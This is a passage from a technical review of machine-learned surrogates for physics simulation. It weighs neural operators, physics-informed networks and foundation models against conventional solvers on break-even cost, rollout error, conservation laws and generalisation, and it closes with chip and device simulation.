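where g is the set of 64 fields, $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform, R the table of weights for each wave (zero for the short ones), W and b the local weights and σ the nonlinearity. Developers train all these weights on solver runs. Because the weights belong to waves and not to grid points, the trained network can also run on a finer grid, though that doesn't by itself make it more accurate.

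The physics-informed networks that disappointed McGreivy work differently from neural operators. Such a network takes a place and a time and returns the temperature there. Training it on the equation, the starting state and the boundary conditions solves a single problem. A new starting state usually means training again, whereas a trained neural operator can handle any starting state of the kind it was trained on. A small mismatch with the equation also doesn't guarantee a small error in the temperature.

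Huang and colleagues cite a controlled comparison from 2024 in which physics-informed networks did not beat the finite element method, a standard conventional technique, on time and accuracy together. They also counted eight different winners in a published contest between eleven variants on eighteen tasks, so no variant is clearly best. Physics-informed networks may still suit problems where measurements are sparse and an unknown constant has to be inferred. The evidence for using them to replace a solver that already works is much weaker than the evidence for neural operators.

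### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose that generating the data and training the network cost B seconds of computing. After that, each use of the network saves the difference between a conventional run and a run of the network. The number of uses that repays the investment is

$$N^* = \frac{B}{C_{\text{solver}} - C_{\text{inference}}}$$

where $C_{\text{inference}}$ is the cost of running the trained network once and $C_{\text{solver}}$ is the cost of a conventional run *with the same error*. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, named this number and worked out how to measure it.

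If a network has an up-front time B of 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, and then produces each solution in 0.05 seconds, it breaks even after about 51,000 runs against an equally accurate conventional solver that takes 2 seconds per run. If the conventional solver takes 0.06 seconds, the network saves only 0.01 seconds per run and breaks even after 10 million runs. If the conventional solver takes less than 0.05 seconds, the network is slower on every run and never breaks even.

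These cases can arise from the same network, because a solver's running time depends on how accurate its answer has to be. In a three-dimensional flow, doubling the grid spacing cuts the work about 16-fold, so a 2-second run takes an eighth of a second. If the network is no more accurate than this coarse run, the coarse run is the fair comparison, and the threshold rises from 51,000 runs to 1.3 million. Köhler counts a deliberately coarsened solver as a surrogate, and such a solver needs no training.

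Many researchers used to skip this comparison. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid problems and found that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. They called for comparisons at equal accuracy, against a solver that suits the problem. They also proposed the breakeven count, but Zhang and colleagues know of nobody who used it before they did.

An AI solver's speed advantage can shrink greatly once data generation and training are counted. In the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, the network solved one fluid problem 440 times faster than the conventional solver, taking 0.005 seconds instead of 2.2, with both running on a graphics processor (GPU). The developers then ran the network 30,000 times to infer a flow's starting state from later observations. Huang and colleagues point out that generating the data and training the network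 had taken about 12 hours, which the original paper also reports. The whole job therefore took about 12 hours with the network and just over 18 with the solver, so the real speed-up was about 1.5-fold. The network broke even after roughly 20,000 runs.

Shortening the network's run time further would barely have helped, because a network ten times faster than the solver already saves 90% of the solver's time on each run, and one a hundred times faster saves 99%. The remaining computation goes into producing data and training. Speed matters mainly because a faster network is usually faster to train as well. In one case that Huang and colleagues measured, a tenfold faster network would lower the break-even threshold from 31,000 runs to about 3,800, with nearly all of the reduction coming from shorter training time.

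### Three tests that ignore the cost of training

Huang and Stuart compared neural networks with conventional solvers on three problems, using a conventional solver suited to each, and measured both elapsed time and the amount of arithmetic. They left out the work of producing data and training the networks, as if each network would be used indefinitely. This favours the networks, so a conventional solver that still takes less time or arithmetic would keep that advantage if data and training were counted.

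One problem was Darcy flow, in which water seeps through the ground, here with some places ten times more permeable than others. The conventional method, multigrid, is close to the best possible because its work grows only in proportion to the number of grid points. The network needed far more arithmetic than multigrid at every accuracy it could reach. It was still slightly faster than multigrid on an ordinary processor, and about ten times faster again on a GPU, because its arithmetic consists of large, regular batches that such hardware handles well. But multigrid ran on a single processor core, so part of the network's speed advantage comes from the hardware rather than the method.

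The networks' errors on this problem leveled off at about 0.5%. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 training examples cut the error from 0.92% to 0.49%, and a much bigger network only got it down to 0.47%. The conventional solver's error roughly halves each time the number of grid points quadruples, and it can keep falling. Huang and Stuart don't give an exact crossover, but someone who needs an error well below half a percent has to use the solver.

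On a swirling two-dimensional fluid, the network was roughly ten times faster than the conventional solver on both ordinary processors and GPUs, but this advantage ended at an error of about 1%. The speedup here came from taking fewer steps. On a 64 × 64 grid, the solver takes 128 small time steps to cover the interval that the network covers in one, and a computer must finish each step before starting the next. The network did about as much total arithmetic as the solver, or more. Each of its predictions was the input to the next, so its errors built up over the 30 steps of the test. The solver's errors accumulate too, but halving its grid spacing and time step cuts them about 16-fold for roughly eight times the computation.

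The most practical problem was predicting the air pressure on the surface of a car. Huang and Stuart trained a network on 4,000 simulated cars from a public collection, and its average error was 12.0%. The conventional program, OpenFOAM, reached 12.1% with a mesh of 22 million cells, which took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. With a mesh of 440,000 cells, its error was 26%. The network has a big advantage because it predicts only the pressure on the bodywork, while the solver has to compute the flow of all the air around the car and repeat the calculation a thousand times or more until the result stops changing.

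The match at 12% is only approximate, because Huang and Stuart scored the network against the simulations in the collection and OpenFOAM against longer runs of their own. Published errors for other neural operators on the same cars are also around 10%, perhaps because the training simulations are themselves somewhat inconsistent. A designer could accept an error of that size when sorting through hundreds of body shapes. However, the network's error was largest for a tall vehicle with sharp pressure changes over the hood, and nothing in its output indicated that this prediction was worse than the others. All of these percentages measure differences from other simulations, not from wind tunnel results, so even a network with zero error would only reproduce a simulation's results faster.

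### Counting the training

Zhang and colleagues also counted the compute used for training. They tested eight networks, four trained from scratch and four adapted from physics foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many kinds of simulation. Networks and solvers ran on the same type of GPU. For each amount of training compute, they looked for the best split between generating data and training on it. Then they coarsened the solver until its error matched the network's and compared the compute each required.

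The table gives their results for one network, a refined Fourier neural operator called FFNO. The budget was 64,000 seconds in every row but the last, where it was 420,000 seconds, or nearly five days.

| Problem | Full conventional run | FFNO's average error | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid, 2D | 0.04 s | 0.14% | 1.6 million |
| Chaotic ripples (Kuramoto–Sivashinsky), 2D | 0.07 s | 0.18% | 7.3 million |
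| Chaotic ripples, 3D | 2.7 s | 0.20% | 94,000 |
| Reacting chemicals that form patterns (Gray–Scott), 2D | 0.48 s | 3.9% | 396,000 |
| Flow past several obstacles, 2D | 137 s | 11% | 3,100 |

Most of the other networks broke even after a similar number of runs, but three never did on the two-dimensional ripples, because a conventional solver matched to their accuracy was faster than a single run of the network. Less training lowers the number of runs needed to break even but makes the network less accurate. With 1,000 seconds of training, FFNO would break even on the swirling fluid after 32,000 runs, with an error of 0.73%.

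The obstacle flows are the encouraging case for AI. They take a long time to simulate, and the conventional solver becomes much less accurate when run only 10% faster. One of the other networks, DPOT, had an average error of 4% on these flows and broke even after about 3,500 runs, saving about 120 of the solver's 137 seconds per run. However, the error measure compares the flow point by point, so it may overstate the error of a coarse solver that produces the right vortices slightly too early or too late. A designer who needed only the average drag could perhaps use a coarser, faster run, and DPOT would then need more runs to break even.

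Zhang and colleagues also didn't count the computation used to train the foundation models originally, on the grounds that many users share it, or the trial runs used to find good training settings. Their thresholds are therefore on the low side for someone starting from nothing.

On another version of the Darcy problem, Huang and colleagues measured how many runs a Fourier neural operator on a GPU needed to break even with a multigrid-based solver on one processor core. No network with an error below 1% broke even in under 31,000 runs. Training made up about 97% of the initial cost, and generating data made up the other 3%.

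Huang and colleagues also repeated the published tests of a network that predicts temperatures in a heat sink. Training it took as much computing as 5.7 million conventional solutions. Each prediction took 28 milliseconds from start to finish, compared with 4 for the solver, so the network could never have made up for the computing used in training. The problem was tiny, with just 47 unknown values, and they treat it as a case where nobody should expect a network to save computing, not as a judgment of the method in general.

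Neural operators also compete with older kinds of surrogate, such as the *reduced basis* method, which extracts the patterns common to a set of solver runs and builds each new answer from them. When a problem has only a few adjustable numbers, this method can be very fast and can guarantee a limit on the error, which no neural operator in these tests does. Neural operators have an advantage on problems like Darcy, where the ground can vary in endless ways. The reduced basis method worked badly there. With 30 patterns its error was 2.1%, and it needed between 125 and 335 patterns to match the network.

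In *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026), Wei, Li and Thuerey, who build AI surrogates, timed them against a conventional solver on the same GPU. The paper describes a way to improve physics foundation models by having the solver correct them during training. The solver was 2.8 to 36 times faster on six of the ten tasks. Their speeds were about equal on two, and the surrogate was 3.0 and 2.6 times faster on the other two. The solver's largest advantage was on two-dimensional ripples, where it took 0.2 milliseconds per frame and the quickest surrogate took 7. The surrogate's largest advantage was on three-dimensional turbulence on a 96 × 96 × 96 grid, where it took 14.8 milliseconds per frame and the solver took 44.5.

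Wei and colleagues didn't match the errors, but doing so would only have helped the solver, because its output was the standard the surrogate was meant to reproduce in these tasks. However, they timed one simulation at a time, and networks often do better when running many at once, as in Zhang and colleagues' timings. Nine of the ten tasks also simulate an idealised box where whatever flows out of one side comes back in at the other. Very fast solvers exist for such boxes but not for the air around a car.

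### Harder problems and higher accuracy

Two of these results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that surrogates become worthwhile after fewer runs as problems get harder. Huang and colleagues found that their Darcy problem required more runs on a finer grid, with the threshold rising from 31,000 on a 64 × 64 grid to 920,000 on a 512 × 512 one.

But a finer grid does not by itself make the problem harder. With 1,000 training examples, the Darcy network had an error of 0.6% to 0.8% on every grid, because the shortage of examples limited its accuracy. The conventional solver could match that error on a 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 grid. A finer grid therefore increased the computation needed to train and run the network, but not the computation the conventional solver needed for the same accuracy. With 500 examples or fewer on the finest grid, the network was slower than the matched solver,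 so it could never make up for the computation spent on training.

Zhang and colleagues made the problem harder by adding a third dimension, simulating a longer stretch of time or making the flow less steady. Each change greatly increased the computation the solver needed for even a mediocre answer, but increased the network's computation far less. The threshold therefore depends on how much computation a solver needs to match the network's accuracy, which can be a lot on a hard problem even when the network is not very accurate.

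A network that breaks even after few runs may still be too inaccurate to use. For the slowest obstacle flows, FFNO had an error of 0.4% and broke even after 8,800 runs. For the fastest, where vortices break away from the obstacles, it broke even after only 2,500 runs, but its error was 28%, which many engineers couldn't accept. Harder problems don't always produce larger errors, though. On the ripples, going from two dimensions to three cut FFNO's threshold from 7.3 million runs to 94,000 and hardly changed its error. If that pattern is common in large three-dimensional problems, the optimists' case is considerably stronger than the simple tests suggest.

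Averages can also hide very bad individual predictions. DPOT's average error on the obstacle flows was 4%, but its worst was 131%, so the error was larger than the flow itself. FFNO's worst error was over 500%. The test cases were of the same kind as the training data, and errors outside that range can be worse. When Zhang and colleagues matched the solver to the worst error instead of the average, most of the thresholds for the obstacle flows rose to around 28,000 runs.

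An automated design search takes thousands of runs, according to Köhler. A surrogate for the obstacle flows would roughly break even on computing time in one such search, and a surrogate for the Darcy problem would need ten or more. A manufacturer that uses the same network for years could easily run that many. Shared data would help most where simulations take a lot of computing time. At the largest budget in the obstacle tests, producing the training runs took between 41% and 65% of the computing time. If the data had already existed, the break-even point for the largest foundation model in the Poseidon family would have fallen from about 3,500 runs to 1,200.

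### Letting the solver finish the job

If networks are good at rough answers and solvers at precise ones, it makes sense to use both. Huang and Stuart suggest using a neural operator to produce a first guess, which a conventional solver then refines to whatever accuracy the user needs.

Neural networks and conventional solvers should work well together because they tend to be weak on different kinds of error. Many conventional solvers start from a guess and repeatedly adjust each point to agree with its neighbours. On the copper ring, this removes short, jagged errors within a few rounds, but a long, smooth error shrinks very slowly because every point already nearly agrees with the points beside it. Networks tend to learn the long waves first and the short ones late or never.

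A method called HINTS alternates between a neural operator and this kind of adjustment. Huang and colleagues report that it solves problems as exactly as the computer's arithmetic allows, even where either half alone stalls or diverges. On large wave problems with over a million unknowns, a version of it was also faster than a widely used conventional package on its default settings, though an expert might have tuned that package to do better. Of all the kinds of hybrid, Huang and colleagues consider the evidence weakest for learned iterative methods in general, because researchers still know little about how such methods fail. (The main known risk is that they stall at a wrong answer.) They rate learned corrections inside a conventional flow solver highest, since several groups have shown speed-ups at matched accuracy and users can still monitor the solver for signs of trouble.

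These hybrids can get below the 0.5% and 12% error floors that the networks reached on their own. But Anandkumar objects to hybrids because the solver still has to run. If the solver still needs a tenth of its former iterations, the hybrid can be at most ten times faster, however fast the network is.

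## Whether learned simulators work beyond the cases they were trained on

Nearly all the errors in the last section were measured on test cases of the same kind as the training data, such as new cars from the same collection. That is a fair test for a surrogate meant to be a faster copy of its solver, but designers and researchers mostly need predictions for cases that nobody has simulated or measured, such as a wing unlike any in the training data or a fluid thinner than any in it. Unless a surrogate stays accurate on those cases, it can't predict better than the solver that produced its training data.

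A learned simulator's failure on cases outside its training data matters more when the system's equations are unknown. If the equations are known, an engineer whose surrogate fails on thin fluids can run the solver on some thin fluids and retrain the surrogate, which takes more computing time. Without the equations, the missing cases have to come from experiments, which the simulator was supposed to replace.

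Searching for a design makes the problem worse. Suppose 10,000 car bodies all have the same drag, and a surrogate predicts each one with a random error of typically 3%. The search picks the body with the lowest predicted drag, and that prediction will be about 12% too low by chance alone. The more designs the search covers, the more likely it is to pick one because of a prediction error.

### Errors that build up over a rollout

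A rollout takes a surrogate outside its training data even if the user never meant to go there. In training, the network usually starts from states that a solver computed, but from the second step of a rollout it starts from its own slightly wrong output. If each step adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor L, the error after n steps is about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

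If each step adds an error of 0.4% and multiplies the existing error by L, the total error after 50 steps is 4% when L is 0.9 and 466% when L is 1.1. L therefore matters far more than the accuracy of a single step, although developers most often train and score simulators on single steps.

Shikhman and Gilbertie ran into this with turbulence in a magnetised fluid, in *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026). A U-Net, a design borrowed from image processing, had an error of 21% after one step, and their own model had 39%. By the end of the rollout the U-Net was at 90% and their model at 59%. Anyone choosing by the one-step score would have picked the wrong model, though 59% isn't much use either. (Turbulence is chaotic, so part of that growth would happen with any simulator.)

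The same network can be stable on one flow and unstable on another. Zhou, Xian and Yang (2026), in *Learning Autoregressive Neural Operators on Solver-Defined Physical Constraint Manifolds*, trained Fourier neural operators on two flows. For a two-dimensional fluid stirred by a steady force, the error was 0.44% after one step and averaged about 500% after 20, and the numbers overflowed before step 50. For fluid in a box with a sliding lid, the error rose from 0.42% to only 0.58% over 50 steps, probably because errors shrink as that flow settles down.

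One remedy is to let the network run on its own output for several steps during training. Zhou and colleagues did this for four steps, but the simulation of the stirred flow still blew up. Another is to train the network to predict how fast the state is changing rather than the next state, so that it has to learn only the small change between steps. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2026) tried this on a swirling fluid in *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators*, and it cut a Fourier neural operator's error on familiar cases from 28% to 3%.

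### Lost detail and broken conservation laws

Suppose a network can't predict which of two places an eddy will reach. A faint eddy in both places gives the smallest average squared error, so a network trained to minimize that error learns to make blurry predictions. The blur compounds over a rollout. Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, found that rollouts smoothed away fine structure regardless of which solver produced the training data. Predictions of average drag may still be accurate, but predictions of a peak temperature or the point where a part cracks may not be.

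Shikhman and Gilbertie measured how well each model reproduced the balance between large and small structures. Compared with their own model, the error was 3.5 times as large for the U-Net and twice as large for a Fourier neural operator. Their model stores each quantity at the same place on the grid as a carefully designed solver does, such as magnetic flux on the faces of grid cells. This arrangement also lets the model obey a conservation law.

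For example, if the copper ring loses no heat, the sum of the temperatures at its 20 points can't change. But a network that predicts each point separately may add a little heat at every step. Developers can penalize this during training, as the equation term in Anandkumar's formula does. The penalty makes violations smaller, but nothing enforces the conservation law once the network is in use.

Projection does enforce it. If the network's predicted changes add up to 2 degrees, subtracting 0.1 from each of the 20 points gives the nearest set of changes that adds up to zero. Or developers can build the law in, by having the network predict the heat F that passes between neighbours:

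$$T_i^{\text{new}} = T_i + F_{i-1/2} - F_{i+1/2}$$

Whatever leaves one point arrives at the next, so the total stays the same even if the network's numbers are badly wrong. Symmetries can also be built in. A network that applies the same weights at every point of the ring will treat a hot spot the same way wherever it is, without having to learn this from examples. This is only correct if the physical system has the same symmetry, which a ring with a clamp on one side does not.

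In an incompressible fluid, as much fluid must leave each cell as enters it. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of imposing this law on the stirred flow. They trained the networks at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 500 and also tested most of them at 700 and 1,000. The Reynolds number measures how far a fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity, and higher values generally mean more turbulent flow. All the methods had errors of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% after one step.

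| Method | Error after 50 steps, familiar range | Error after 50 steps, higher Reynolds numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | overflowed | overflowed |
| Penalty for breaking the conservation law | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| Penalty for breaking the whole equation | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Law built into the output | 93% | not reported |
| Projecting each predicted state | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| Projecting each change, then the state | 4.3% | 9.6% |

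Nearly any constraint stopped the explosion, and here the penalties did almost as well as projection, but they are less dependable elsewhere. In the box with the lid, the penalty on the whole equation raised the error after 50 steps from 0.58% to 33%, while projecting both the change and the state lowered it to 0.39%.

The network with the built-in conservation law conserved fluid almost perfectly and was still 93% wrong. A conservation law rules out impossible states, but an enormous number of wrong states still satisfy it. The ring, for example, has the same total heat whether the heat is spread evenly or concentrated in one place. Likewise, outside the training range, the best method kept conserving fluid while its error doubled.

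Shikhman and Gilbertie's guarantee was also weaker in practice. Magnetic field lines have no endpoints, and the network can't add any in its internal representation. But when the researchers converted its predictions to an ordinary grid, the measured violation was only 6% smaller than the U-Net's.

A change of grid is another kind of unfamiliar case. Caltech reports that neural operators trained on 128 × 128 grids, using a new general recipe from Anandkumar and colleagues, stayed accurate on 64 × 64 and 256 × 256 grids. This is useful, but only the level of detail changed, not the physics. Learned simulators also don't automatically stay accurate on a new grid during a rollout. When Zhou and colleagues doubled the resolution of the stirred flow, the method that projects only the finished state produced errors averaging over 5,000 times the size of the flow, even though it still conserved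 fluid.

### Putting the equation inside the network

Constraints say what can't happen. Gopakumar and colleagues went further and gave the network most of the equation. For an incompressible fluid with velocity v and viscosity ν, their model computes

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = -N_\theta(\mathbf{v}) + \nu\,\nabla^2\mathbf{v}$$

The model uses ordinary arithmetic to compute the last term, which spreads out differences in velocity much as the heat equation spreads out heat. The network N learns only how the flow carries itself along and how pressure affects it. When someone changes the viscosity, the model multiplies by the new value, so it doesn't have to learn the effect of viscosity from examples.

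A Fourier neural operator that predicted the next state had an error of 48% on viscosities and starting flows unlike those in training. Predicting the rate of change instead reduced the error to 13%, and adding the equation's structure reduced it only slightly further, to 12%. A vision transformer had an error of 1.6% on familiar cases and 31% on unfamiliar ones, even with the equation's structure added.

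Their results for a compressible gas are more encouraging. Building in the known equation made the model more accurate on unfamiliar cases, though less accurate on familiar ones. That model had an error of 6.0% on familiar cases and 5.7% on unfamiliar ones. The version that learned the whole rate of change had an error of 2.5% on familiar cases, which tripled to 7.6% on unfamiliar ones.

The method needs the complete equations, and Gopakumar and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding which parts of them the network should handle and which should be calculated directly. So it helps most where a conventional solver already exists but is slow.

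### One network for many kinds of physics

Physics foundation models rest on a different hope, that a network trained on enough kinds of physics will also work on new ones. Developers first train one large network on simulations of many systems, typically by giving it a few successive frames and having it predict the next ones. These systems share ingredients, such as diffusion, and *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) gives this as the reason the training should carry over. Developers then fine-tune the network, training it further on a smaller set of solver runs for the problem they care about. "Transfer" therefore usually means that the model needs fewer solver runs for a new problem, and rarely that it can predict a new kind of physics without any.

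*Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) proposes testing whether knowledge transfers between fields by training a network on field A, fine-tuning it on field B, and comparing it with a network trained on B alone with the same amount of computing. Ho leads Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that builds such models, and reports that in early tests, training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics. Ho also suggests that with enough data a model may learn conservation laws without anyone building them in, but concedes that nobody has a rigorous measure of how much knowledge transfers between fields.

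Polymathic AI released Walrus, its model of fluids, in 2025. Walrus learned from the Well, a collection of 15 terabytes of simulations of 19 scenarios, from merging neutron stars to sound waves. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* describes Walrus as able to apply what it learned from one kind of system to seemingly unrelated ones. Another of the foundation's articles, *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (Tompa, 2026), describes a newer model of active regions on the sun. Its project leader, Rudy Morel, says it stays accurate for orders of magnitude longer than other groups' models. That would be impressive, especially because the model learned from satellite observations rather than from a solver. But the foundation supports Polymathic AI, and neither article gives error figures.

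The best independent evidence is less favorable. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five foundation models on eight kinds of dynamics. They included an earlier model by Walrus's lead developer, Michael McCabe, but not Walrus itself. In a test similar to Ho's, they compared each pretrained model with a network of the same size and design trained from scratch. Pretraining made the predictions worse in 15 of the 40 combinations of model and dynamics. Bigger pretrained models did worse than the small version in a quarter of cases.

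The unfamiliar cases were fairly ordinary. Chu and colleagues made a system appear to evolve faster or slower by keeping fewer or more frames of the same simulation. On the hardest of these tests, the error was seven to eight times its level on familiar cases. Making the starting patterns simpler or more complicated than those in training raised the error much less. Even on familiar cases, errors ranged from about 1% on a simple equation for a spreading population to 133% for one model on waves.

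Training on a more complex mixture of cases lowered errors on familiar conditions but made errors rise by a larger factor on unfamiliar ones, partly because the familiar errors used for comparison had fallen. These results don't prove that larger models will fail. Pretraining helped in 25 of the 40 combinations, but users can't assume it will help with a particular problem.

GeoPT, from MIT and Tsinghua University, uses no simulations in the first stage of training. A single detailed simulation of a car can take 61,000 processor-hours (Wu, Guo and colleagues, *GeoPT*, 2026), while three-dimensional shapes are freely available in huge numbers. But training on shapes alone made later predictions of airflow worse than no pretraining, because a static shape doesn't indicate which side faces the wind.

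So Wu and colleagues added artificial motion. They scatter points around a shape, give each a random velocity and let it travel in a straight line until it hits the surface. The network has to predict how each point's position relative to the surface changes along the way. This teaches the network that direction matters and that solid objects block movement, though it doesn't simulate air. For a real problem, they replace the random velocities with the actual direction and speed of the wind or impact, then fine-tune the network on solver runs.

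In simulations of cars, aircraft, ships and crashes, GeoPT needed 20% to 60% fewer solver runs to reach the same accuracy. For a project that would otherwise need 100 of those car simulations, that saves 1.2 million to 3.7 million processor-hours. *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (Shipps, 2026), MIT's own account, quotes Wu's hope that engineers will be able to run fewer physical experiments, but the published figures only measure the reduction in simulations. They also come from problems with a single steady answer, so rollout errors never arise.

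The most ambitious claim comes from Accelerated Understanding, a company that Anandkumar founded with the engineer Benedikt Jenik and launched on 25 August 2026. The company says its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, according to Dastin's Reuters report, *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*. That would be enough for five quantities at every point of a grid with 10,000 points on each side. Anandkumar also says that one such AI can handle any physics query a business has. Only the second claim is about transfer, and the report gives no accuracy figures for either. The obvious test would be to leave one kind of physics out of the training and see how many runs the model then needs to learn it.

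### Copying the solver's mistakes

Most of these scores measure agreement with a solver, so a high score doesn't show whether a surrogate has learned the true equation or the solver's version of it. Patel worked out a way to distinguish the two.

When a steady flow carries a pattern of dye around a loop of pipe, every wave in the pattern should keep its height and move with the flow. Patel used two old, simple solvers that make different errors. The *upwind* scheme moves waves at the right speed at the settings Patel chose, but flattens them. A wave four grid cells long drops to 71% of its original height after one step and 3% after ten. The *Crank–Nicolson* scheme keeps the height but moves short waves too slowly.

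Patel trained identical networks on each solver's output, then fed them one wave at a time. Dividing the wave that comes out by the wave that went in gives a complex number G, the *Fourier symbol*, whose size shows the change in height and whose angle shows the shift. The exact equation and the solver each have a known G as well, so Patel could place the network between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Re}\big[(G_{\text{network}}-G_{\text{exact}})\,\overline{(G_{\text{solver}}-G_{\text{exact}})}\big]}{|G_{\text{solver}}-G_{\text{exact}}|^2}$$

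An α of 0 means the network has copied none of the solver's error, and an α of 1 means it has copied all of it. Both networks scored 1.000. Over the shorter half of the waves, the solver with the flattening fault kept 39.5% of the height on average, and so did the network that learned from it.

Networks tend to blur short waves anyway, so flattened waves alone would be weak evidence that a network had copied its solver's errors. Patel therefore also used data from the Crank–Nicolson solver, and the network trained on it moved waves too slowly by exactly the solver's amount, which blurring can't explain. The difference between the two networks was more than 99.8% of what perfect copying would produce. A Fourier neural operator also copied the solvers' errors, but it learned the true motion almost perfectly when Patel trained it on exact solutions, which shows that the errors came from the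 training data and not from an inability to learn the right equation.

The usual test would have missed this because it compares the network with new runs of the same solver. A network that copies the solver's errors therefore scores better than one that solves the equation correctly. The effect also appeared in a nonlinear equation, where the networks' results were 5 and 27 times closer to those of the solver they were trained on than to those of a much more accurate one.

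These were one-dimensional problems with deliberately crude solvers, and a good industrial solver on a fine grid has much smaller errors for a network to copy. Fine-tuning on 25 exact examples brought α to about zero, although the network's overall error stayed at the limit set by its design. If something similar works with laboratory measurements, a few good experiments could remove a bias that more solver runs would only reinforce, but nobody has shown this at scale.

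### What a user can know about the error

*Conformal prediction* can give an engineer a probabilistic limit on any network's prediction error, provided the new case resembles the training cases. The engineer holds back 99 solver runs from training, measures the surrogate's error on each and takes the 90th smallest. A new case drawn from the same pool has at least a 90% chance of an error no larger than that. But the 90% is an average over the whole pool, so errors may nearly always exceed the limit for some group of cases. The guarantee also no longer applies when the new case comes from outside the pool.

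Developers often check predictions for unfamiliar cases by training several networks from different random starting points and seeing whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the predictions are right. In Patel's results, separately trained networks of two quite different designs agreed to three decimal places on how much of a wave's height survives, but all of them were wrong by the same large amount because they had the same training data.

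Some models produce a range of predictions. The Simons Foundation describes a model of the sun that generates a set of plausible futures, because the surface's behavior depends partly on the interior, which nobody can observe. The range represents the model's uncertainty, and researchers still have to check it against what the sun does.

If the equations are known, the user can also put the prediction into them and see how badly it fits. For a steady, linear problem, written Au = f, this gives a real guarantee:

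$$\|u_{\text{predicted}}-u_{\text{true}}\| \;\le\; \|A^{-1}\|\;\|f-Au_{\text{predicted}}\|$$

The last factor is the misfit, which is quick to compute. The factor before it measures how large an error a given misfit can cause. For heat in a metal part, this factor is often manageable. In a chaotic flow, it grows exponentially with time, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. The guarantee also does not cover errors in the equations themselves.

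Any of these warnings can trigger a switch to the full solver. For safety-critical uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend error estimates, independent validation, and a verified solver kept in reserve. But networks that all make the same mistake give no warning, so they don't trigger the switch.

A designer can rely less on warnings by running the solver on every shortlisted design, adding the results to the training data and searching again. This catches designs that were shortlisted because of the surrogate's errors, wherever in the range they lie. If a system has no trustworthy solver, each check has to be an experiment.

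## Simulating chips and how they are made

A first batch of an advanced chip takes months to make and costs millions of dollars, so chip designers check nearly everything on a computer first. They use a stack of simulators, each using numbers from the level below. A logic simulator treats a transistor as a switch. A circuit simulator uses a formula for the current through the transistor, and a device simulator calculates that current from the transistor's shape and materials, which depend on how the factory (the *fab*) processed the silicon. The rules are exact for logic and become less certain at lower levels.

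### Logic

A digital chip is a network of gates that turn ones and zeros into other ones and zeros. A simulator applies the gates' rules at every tick of the clock. A correctly made chip will produce exactly the same bits as the simulation.

The difficulty in simulating chips is speed. A program might plausibly simulate a large processor at 1,000 clock ticks per second, so simulating one second of a 3-gigahertz chip's operation would take 35 days. An emulator, a special-purpose machine that might run a million ticks per second, would take 50 minutes. Testing every case is also impossible for a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, because it has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Designers often prove such circuits correct instead, which doesn't require checking the inputs one by one.

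A surrogate model of chip logic that got 99.9% of the bits right would be nearly useless, because one wrong bit can crash a program. AI can still write tests, choose which to run and look for proofs, but engineers replaced most physical testing of logic with simulation long ago, without using AI.

### Circuits

Analogue circuits, such as radios and power supplies, work with continuous voltages. Designers simulate them with SPICE, a family of programs that look for the voltages at which the current flowing into every junction equals the current flowing out. Take a 1-volt supply, a 1,000-ohm resistor and a diode in a row. The same current has to pass through both parts, so

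$$\frac{1-V}{1000} = I_s\left(e^{V/U}-1\right)$$

where V is the voltage across the diode, U is about 0.026 volts at room temperature, and $I_s$ is a constant for that diode, say 10⁻¹² amperes. The program guesses V, compares the two sides and corrects the guess until they agree, at about 0.52 volts and half a milliampere. A real circuit has thousands of such equations, which the program has to solve again at every time step.

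The right-hand side is a *compact model*, a formula that stands in for the physics inside the device. A transistor's compact model is much longer, and engineers have to fit its constants to measurements. AI can speed up that fitting. *Surrogate-Assisted Compact-Model Extraction for SKY130 CMOS at 77 K* (2026) describes how this was done for transistors cooled to the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers first ran SPICE with many different sets of constants and trained a neural network to predict the resulting currents. They then used the network in a search that adjusted the most promising sets to bring the predicted currents closer to the measured ones. Because the network can rank similar candidates in the wrong order, they recalculated the currents in SPICE for the sets the search had chosen.

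This division of labour is sensible because the network's errors can waste some of the search but can't affect the reported currents. Because the fit is to real transistors, it can also make the simulator's predictions more accurate as well as faster. An AI that designs circuits can use SPICE to check its designs in the same way, which makes Bezos's claim about an analogue chip in 12 hours more believable than his claim about a valve.

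### Inside a transistor

When no compact model exists yet, because the transistor is new, engineers use technology computer-aided design (TCAD). A TCAD program divides the device into a mesh and solves for the electric potential and the movement of electrons and holes. (A hole is a missing electron, which behaves like a positive charge.) The density of electrons at each point is

$$n = n_i\,e^{(\psi-\phi_n)/U}$$

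where ψ is the potential, $\phi_n$ is a second voltage whose slope drives the electron current, $n_i$ is a constant of the material, and U is again about 26 millivolts. The exponential makes this hard for a network to learn. An error of 1 millivolt in the potential changes the density by 4%, and an error of 22 millivolts changes it by a factor of 2.3.

*A physics-informed uncertainty-aware surrogate for p-n junction diodes* (Kulkarni, 2026) shows that, even for one of the simplest devices, a small error in the predicted state doesn't guarantee a small error in the quantity an engineer wants. Its network takes a diode's length, doping (the concentration of added impurities) and applied voltage, and predicts the state inside. On 246 new diodes, the median error was 0.11% for the potential and 0.70% for the current, which was calculated with a formula that integrates the potential across the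 device. The more obvious method, which takes slopes of the network's output, gave currents wrong by about a factor of ten in long, heavily doped diodes. For a two-dimensional diode, it gave a current in the wrong direction, although the predicted state was accurate.

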